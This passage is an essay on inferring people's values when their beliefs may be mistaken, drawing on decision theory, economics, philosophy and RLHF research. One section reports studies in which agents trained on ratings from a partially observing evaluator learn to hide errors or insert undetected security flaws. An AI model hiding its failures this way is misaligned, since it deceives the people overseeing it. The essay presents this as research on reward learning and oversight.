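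This is a good description of how it feels to have an idea criticised. It challenges the third and fourth conditions, since Conjecture says that changing beliefs can change values and vice versa. Conjecture also suggests that sharp beliefs and values don't exist until somebody makes the effort, so there may not always be a pair (b, u) to describe.

The argument from parameters is weaker, because an entangled model needs parameters too. If ten beliefs can each affect ten values, a full description of their effects may take a hundred numbers. A factored model with a dozen corrections could easily be shorter. To be the simpler model, the entangled one would have to derive many biases from a few principles, and Conjecture doesn't propose any principles exact enough to test.

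Some of the cases also have simpler explanations. One reader who commented on *Human decision processes are not well factored* pointed out that people get most of their information about distant matters from others. Believing whatever an opponent says would leave them open to manipulation. Someone who discounts an opponent's figures may therefore have a belief about the source, which a factored model can easily include. Another comment was that people can't keep the components fully separate because nobody can update every possible picture of the world on every piece of evidence, so they have to rely on shortcuts. This may well be true, but a shortcut that saves effort need not favour what the person wants.

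*Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* gives a different example of entanglement, based on predictive processing. A person who strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that bring them about, because this makes the prediction come true. The essay concludes that such a person's beliefs and motivations can hardly be disentangled. But an ordinary factored model can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a man values a job at 10, counts the time and stress of applying as a loss of 2, and gives himself a 0.1 chance of getting it. Applying is worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, so he doesn't apply, and he stays unemployed as he expected. An observer who overlooks his pessimism will think he didn't want the job.

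### Wanting to believe

A model can keep beliefs and preferences separate and still let preferences influence beliefs, by giving people preferences about their own beliefs as well as about the world. A mother who wants her son not to bully anyone may also want to keep believing that he doesn't. In *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, Hyland and Albarracin (2025) build such a model by adding preferences about beliefs to the usual preferences about observations in active inference.

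In their model, a person with prior credences p sees some evidence o and adopts the new credences q that give the highest value of:

U(q) + α × E[ln p(o | s)] − λ × D(q ‖ p)

U(q) is how pleasant or useful it is to hold the beliefs q. The second term is higher if those beliefs explain the evidence well, and α is how much she cares about that. D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far q is from her old beliefs, and λ is how heavily that distance counts against q. If U is constant and α and λ are both 1, Bayes' rule gives the best q.

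Suppose there are just two possibilities, and that the pleasure of believing one of them grows in proportion to her credence in it. Let w be how much more she would enjoy being certain of the first than of the second. Setting the derivative to zero then gives:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^(α/λ) × e^(w/λ)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the first possibility is true than if the second is. The last factor is the effect of the wish, which multiplies the odds as another piece of evidence would.

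Take three people who each have a credence of 0.2 that a boy is bullying a classmate. They all read a teacher's report that is four times as likely if he is. One has no stake in the matter. His mother would much rather believe that he isn't doing it, with w = −ln 4, and a neighbour who has never liked him has w = +ln 4. With α = 1, the model gives:

| | New credence if λ = 1 | New credence if λ = 2 |
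| --- | --- | --- |
| No stake | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Mother | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neighbour | 0.8 | 0.5 |

When λ is 1, the mother's wish exactly cancels the report, and she and the neighbour end up with very different beliefs although they started with the same ones and read the same words. Doubling λ, the penalty for changing their minds, brings them closer together because it weakens the effect of the wish as well as that of the evidence. In Hyland and Albarracin's simulations, two agents with opposite wishes likewise disagreed sharply when λ was low and moved closer together as it rose, though not necessarily closer to the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives.

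In another simulation, an agent chose between a welcome piece of evidence that was far from what it already thought and an unwelcome piece that was closer. It chose the welcome one when λ was low and the unwelcome one when λ was high. All of these results come from simulations, and Hyland and Albarracin say their model still needs testing on people. People may resist changing their beliefs partly for social reasons. Hyland and Albarracin cite research in which American partisans expected much more hostility from their own side for voicing dissent than they actually met.

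A person like this meets the first condition, because any credences could occur with any wishes. She violates the third, because her wishes partly determine what she learns. So the model is consistent with Conjecture's evidence but still has a separate b and u. Her belief also keeps its direction of fit. Wanting to hold it doesn't make it a desire, and it is still mistaken if her son is a bully.

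With a suitable w, the formula can turn any credence between 0 and 1 into any other, so a single change of mind can't refute it. An observer also can't tell from the final credence alone whether someone was influenced by a wish or had a different starting point. Someone with no stake who began with a credence of 0.5 would reach 0.8 after reading the report, as the neighbour did. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand's objection therefore also applies to this model. To tell which explanation is right, an observer has to know what people believed beforehand or find some other effect of the wish.

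An observer who misjudges the mother's credence can also misjudge her preferences. Suppose the school offers a course that would stop any bullying. She values stopping the bullying at 10 and avoiding the time and embarrassment of the course at 3. Her credence that her child is bullying another is 0.2, so the course is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to her, and she declines. An observer who assumes that she read the report impartially gives her a credence of 0.5, and has to conclude that she values stopping the bullying at less than 3/0.5 = 6. He will think she declined because she cares too little about the other child, when in fact her credence is low because she can't bear to think badly of her own child.

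A mother's wish to think well of her son could affect whether she opens a second letter from the school about his alleged bullying. If she merely thought it unlikely that he was a bully, she would have no reason to leave the letter unopened, since reading it takes almost no effort and might help her decide what to do. But if she values her good opinion of him for its own sake, she might avoid reading it.

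## How should wants be inferred when beliefs may be wrong?

When the mother declined the school's course, the observer guessed how likely she thought it was that her son was a bully, and concluded that she cared too little about the other child. If he had asked her instead, and she had said 20 per cent, he could have concluded only that she valued stopping the bullying at less than 3/0.2 = 15. She could still have cared a good deal about the other child.

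### Asking people what they expect

Economists traditionally avoided asking people what they expect, because they trusted what people do more than what people say. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Charles Manski argued that economists should ask people to state their probabilities in numbers, so that researchers could check the assumption of rational expectations or do without it.

For *Pill, Patch, or Shot?* (2008), Adeline Delavande asked women how likely they thought outcomes such as pregnancy would be with different methods of contraception. She used their answers and the methods they had chosen to estimate how much each outcome mattered to them. Suppose two women both take the pill, although an implant would be more reliable. One thinks the pill fails one woman in 100 each year, and the other thinks it fails one in ten. If they agree about everything else, the second woman is accepting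 what she believes is a much bigger risk, so she probably minds pregnancy less or the implant more. An observer who assumed that both women believed the official failure rate would miss this difference.

The method assumes that the number someone gives is the credence that guides her choice. But many people who say "50 per cent" mean they have no idea. People may also adjust their answers to fit what they have already done. If a woman chose the pill because her sister takes it, and now says it hardly ever fails, the observer will overestimate how much reliability mattered to her. A mother who can't bear to think badly of her son may not give a stranger an honest number, even if she has one.

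### Correcting beliefs and watching again

An observer who doesn't trust such answers can give people accurate information and see whether they act differently. Robert Jensen did this with eighth-grade boys in the Dominican Republic, in *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (2010). The boys thought finishing secondary school would raise their earnings very little, although surveys showed it raised them a lot. Jensen gave the real figures to boys at randomly chosen schools. Over the next four years, they completed 0.20 to 0.35 more years of school, on average, than boys who hadn't heard the figures. An observer who assumed that all the boys knew the figures would have attributed some of their early leaving to a dislike of school.

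Information can also help to measure how much people want something. In *Determinants of College Major Choice* (2015), Matthew Wiswall and Basit Zafar asked students what they expected to earn with different degrees and how likely they were to choose each one. They then showed the students what graduates actually earned and asked again. A simplified version of the reasoning is:

ln(chance of economics / chance of history) = k × (extra pay expected from economics) + taste for economics

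Suppose a student expects economics to pay 30 per cent more than history and gives herself a 69 per cent chance of choosing it, so the left-hand side is 0.80. After seeing the figures, she expects only 10 per cent more pay, and her chance of choosing economics falls to 65 per cent, which makes the left-hand side 0.62. Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels her taste and leaves 0.18 = 20k, so k is 0.009. Expected pay therefore accounted for 0.27 of the original 0.80, and taste for the other 0.53.

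Wiswall and Zafar found that tastes mattered more than earnings or ability in students' choice of subject. They also found that comparing different students at one moment exaggerates the effect of pay, because students who like a subject tend to expect to earn more from it.

The subtraction works only if the student's taste for economics is the same before and after she sees the figures, which is the fourth condition for factorisation. Some information changes wants as well as beliefs. If a smoker sees photographs of diseased lungs and quits, he may have learned that smoking is riskier than he thought, or he may now find cigarettes disgusting. The researcher could ask him to estimate the risk before and after. If his estimate hasn't changed, the photographs probably changed what he wants. She could also give a second group the same statistics without the photographs. A lack of response is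 also hard to interpret, since a boy who learns that staying in school raises earnings may still leave because his family needs his wages.

### What would she want if she knew?

Sometimes nobody can inform a person in time, and the observer has to work out what she would want if she knew the facts. Some philosophers define a person's good in roughly this way. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew all this would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and Railton says that drinking them is what is good for him.

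Lonnie's case is easy to handle with a factorised model. We keep his utilities, which rank feeling better above feeling ill, and replace his false belief about milk with a true one. The calculation is harder when someone doesn't know what an outcome would be like. A woman who has always lived alone may have no settled utility for sharing a house with six other people. To be fully informed about it, she might have to live that way for a year, and by then she might be more sociable or much less patient, and so want something different.

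Connie Rosati objected in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that taking in all the relevant information could change someone's character so much that the informed person's reactions would have no special authority for the person she used to be. Railton's version of the account partly allows for this, because the informed self chooses for the actual one. Someone who had trained her palate might want expensive wine for herself and still advise her untrained self to buy the cheap bottle. But the training may also have changed how much she thinks wine matters.

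In practice, the observer can correct a person's beliefs about consequences without adding wants that she would gain only from a new experience. For Lonnie, this gives the same answer as full information. It gives no answer for the woman and the shared house, and she might do better to try the house for a month.

### Rating what seems to have happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators compare pairs of samples of an AI system's behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their comparisons, and developers train the system to maximise that reward. An evaluator who sees only part of what the system did has to judge it by what she believes it did.

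In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an example in which an AI agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. Suppose the evaluator values a failed installation at −5, a failed installation with the error hidden at −6, and no attempt at 0. A hidden failure and no attempt leave the same log. If she thinks they are equally likely, she rates this log at 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3, which is higher than the −5 she gives a visible failure. Training on her ratings therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors. She would rate the visible failure higher only if she thought the probability that the log hid a failure was above 5/6.

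An evaluator's suspicion can also teach the agent the wrong behavior. In a second example, the log records failures, but it records a success only if the agent asks for a long report, which the evaluator dislikes. Suppose she values a success without the report at 5 and a success with it at 4. If her credence that silence in the log means success is 0.1, she rates silence at 0.5, so the agent learns to produce the long report. If her credence is 0.9, she rates silence at 4.5, and the agent learns not to install the software at all.

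Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation as a policy looking better to the evaluator than the best policy would, while also making her overrate the agent more. They define overjustification as a policy correcting her underestimates but leaving her worse off. Suppose the same events always look the same to her, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to her. They prove that if training on her ratings then produces a worse policy, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

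If the developers knew what the evaluator believed had happened, they could treat her rating as a judgement of that. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary training never found the best policy. A version that used her actual beliefs found it in three cases, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors. If she rates this log at 6 and thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, they could be worth 6 each, or 2 and 10, and even unlimited ratings would determine only their average.

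### The flaw she didn't notice

The 2024 model gives the evaluator a probability for every possible sequence of events, which no real evaluator has. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes her beliefs by a short list of features. For each feature, the model multiplies how strongly she believes it is present by how much she values it, and her rating is the sum of these products. An early experiment shows why modeling beliefs could help. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but sometimes it was only in front of the ball, and evaluators watching a video thought it had succeeded. If the developers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have counted the good ratings as approval of grasping.

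One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns blocks of computer code. The table shows what the evaluator believes about five blocks, with invented ratings. She has missed a security flaw in block 5.

| Block | Security flaw | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Her rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
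| 5 | 0 (really 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose she has rated only blocks 2 to 5. Let s be the value she puts on a syntax error and v the value she puts on validity. Blocks 2 and 4 give s + v = 2 and 3s + 2v = 1, so v = 5 and s = −3. Block 3 then implies that she values simplicity at 2.

An observer who assumes that she saw the flaw in block 5 reads her rating as flaw + 5 = 5 and concludes that she doesn't mind security flaws. If the observer knows that she missed it, block 5 provides no evidence about how she values flaws. Her ratings would then fit any value for a flaw, including a positive one, so a system trained on a wrong guess about that value could add flaws on purpose.

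Now she rates block 1, where she does notice the flaw. This gives flaw + 5 = −5, so a flaw is worth −10 to her. The second observer can also work out that block 5 is really worth −5 to her, although she rated it 5. The first observer has two blocks that look the same to him but have ratings of −5 and 5. His best compromise is to value a flaw at −5, half as bad as she thinks it is.

So an evaluator doesn't have to understand everything she rates. In this example, she only has to notice a flaw sometimes, and the observer has to know when she does. If she never noticed a flaw, her ratings would contain no information about flaws. The observer also can't infer her beliefs from the ratings alone because, as Lang and Forré point out, a model with a single feature, "goodness", fits any set of ratings, much as some belief can always be found to explain what a vending machine does.

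Nobody can list what a real evaluator believes about thousands of pieces of code. Lang and Forré suggest using another AI model in her place, perhaps one instructed to think like a typical evaluator, or an earlier version of the same model that might have similar blind spots. They call this part of their proposal speculative and have not tested it.

The learning system may have incomplete information too. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers systems that observe a user's words and clicks but not her beliefs, goals or mood. A user may write the same "OK, thanks" because she has what she needs or because she has given up. A reward model that uses only the latest message can't distinguish these cases, but one that also estimates the user's hidden state from the conversation so far may be able to. Whether this improves the inferred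 rewards depends on how accurate the estimates are and how many comparisons the system has.

### Do comparisons track reward or regret?

Even an evaluator who sees everything in two video clips may judge them partly by what she expects to happen afterwards. The usual assumption is that she prefers the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that she prefers the clip with less regret, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best possible decisions. If the outcome of each action is certain, then:

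regret = value at the start − (reward during the clip + value at the end)

Here "value" is the most that anyone could achieve from that point on. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other starts with a car about to crash, which then escapes with a scrape. With invented numbers:

| | Speeds towards the wall | Escapes with a scrape |
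| --- | --- | --- |
| Value at the start | 0 | −5 |
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −5 |
| Value at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the driving in the second. The two models also differ in how they handle luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins gets a high total reward, but buying the ticket may still have been a bad decision. When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues measure regret by the expected value of each action, so winning doesn't reduce the regret for buying the ticket.

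In a simple grid world, regret predicted people's comparisons better than total reward did. Unlimited comparisons based on regret also provably determine a reward function whose best policies are correct, while comparisons based on total reward sometimes don't. But the regret model assumes that the evaluator can recognise the best decision when she sees it. This is another version of rational expectations, and it will be least accurate on tasks she knows little about.

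It also assumes that she expects the best decisions to follow. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces this assumption with her beliefs about what the agent can do. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A safe trip is worth 10 by the cliff and 6 inland, and going over the edge is worth −100. An evaluator who thinks the car has a 1 per cent chance of going over values the cliff road at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so she prefers it. Another who puts the chance at 10 per cent values it at −1 and prefers the inland road. They want the same things, but an observer who ignored their beliefs about the car would conclude that one of them cares more about speed.

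Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect people's comparisons. One group first watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. All three groups then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the car crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

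The video of the crashes lowered people's opinion of the car, judging by their written comments. But it might also have made them care more about safety. Asking the same people to judge a different car with a good safety record would help separate the two effects.

To get useful comparisons, developers would want evaluators to have accurate beliefs about what the trained system will be able to do. In simulations where half of the agent's moves were random, its average score was −7.4 if the evaluator knew this and −8.5 if she expected perfect control. When a tenth were random, though, the agent scored 3.1 with the evaluator who expected perfect control and 1.5 with the one who knew about the randomness. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators representative samples of the system's current behaviour, and warn that hiding its failures from them would be manipulation.

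Researchers were still proposing different models in 2026. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a chatbot's answer against better answers they can imagine, and bases a training method on regret. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between total reward and regret. Its evaluator considers what would happen after the clip ends, but only under the policy she is judging. This may require far less knowledge than identifying the best policy.

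*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that confusing the two models can be harmless. If people judge by regret and a system treats their judgements as being about total reward, the reward it learns still leads to an equally good policy. This is because the system learns r(s, a) + β × (expected value of the next state) − (value of the current state), which is potential-based reward shaping with h equal to the value of each state. But the learned reward can give wrong forecasts once the consequences of actions change, as it did for the commuter who seemed to enjoy the tram.

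### Can people be wrong about what they want?

All these methods assume that the person has definite wants, even if the observer can't see them. But people often say things like "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I didn't enjoy it." In an online essay, *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell take such remarks literally. They propose that people have beliefs about their own values and revise those beliefs like any others, using felt reward, such as pleasure or disgust, as evidence.

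Their example is a man eating escamoles for the first time. He enjoys them and concludes they are good. Then someone tells him they are ant larvae, and his disgust lowers his opinion. Someone else says they are very healthy, which raises his opinion again without any new feeling, because he already values health. Finally, he reflects that any insect in his mouth would disgust him. His disgust is therefore weak evidence of what he values, so he partly reverses the drop it caused.

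That last step follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose his credence that he wouldn't value eating escamoles is 0.2, and that he would feel disgust nine times out of ten if he wouldn't value it and one time in ten if he would. Feeling disgust should then raise his credence to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. But if a reflex would make him feel disgust nine times out of ten either way, his credence should stay at 0.2.

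If Wentworth and Lorell are right, some apparent changes in what people want are consistent with the fourth condition for factorisation, because the man's utilities stay the same while his credences about them change. His belief about his values has a mind-to-world direction of fit and can be false, while the values themselves have the opposite direction. But felt reward doesn't bridge Hume's gap, because it is only evidence of what he values. Even to learn that, he has to make a normative assumption about himself, that pleasure usually indicates his values and disgust at insects doesn't.

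The main objection is that a person may have no fixed values for his beliefs to be right about. If a woman loved nightclubs at 20 and prefers gardening at 50, her wants may have changed, rather than her knowledge of what she had wanted all along. They may change again without getting closer to any fact. Wentworth and Lorell's best evidence is how people talk, but people could talk and reason as if they had fixed values without having any. It is also unclear which feelings to explain away. If a man enjoys gambling only when he has been drinking, he could say that drink hides his dislike of gambling or that it reveals how much he likes it.

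The two views differ on whether the order of people's experiences should affect their preferences. Suppose researchers give two groups the same 20 unfamiliar foods in different orders. If people are discovering tastes they already have, the groups should end up with similar rankings. If trying the foods forms their tastes, the order could have a lasting effect on the rankings. Similar rankings would support the first view for food, but wouldn't show that people also have a settled preference about whether to have children.

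An observer who thinks people discover their wants should treat what a woman says she wants as evidence, and give it more weight once she has tried the alternatives. Helping her try things is then a good way to find out what she wants. An observer who thinks wants merely shift has less reason to trust her later preferences over her present ones. He should record when she expressed each preference, ask again before acting on an old one, and remember that offering her an experience may change what she wants. If she is thinking of leaving the law to open a bakery, both observers could suggest that she work in one for a month. The first would expect her to come back with a better idea of what she had wanted all along, while the second would tell her beforehand that the month might change what she wants.
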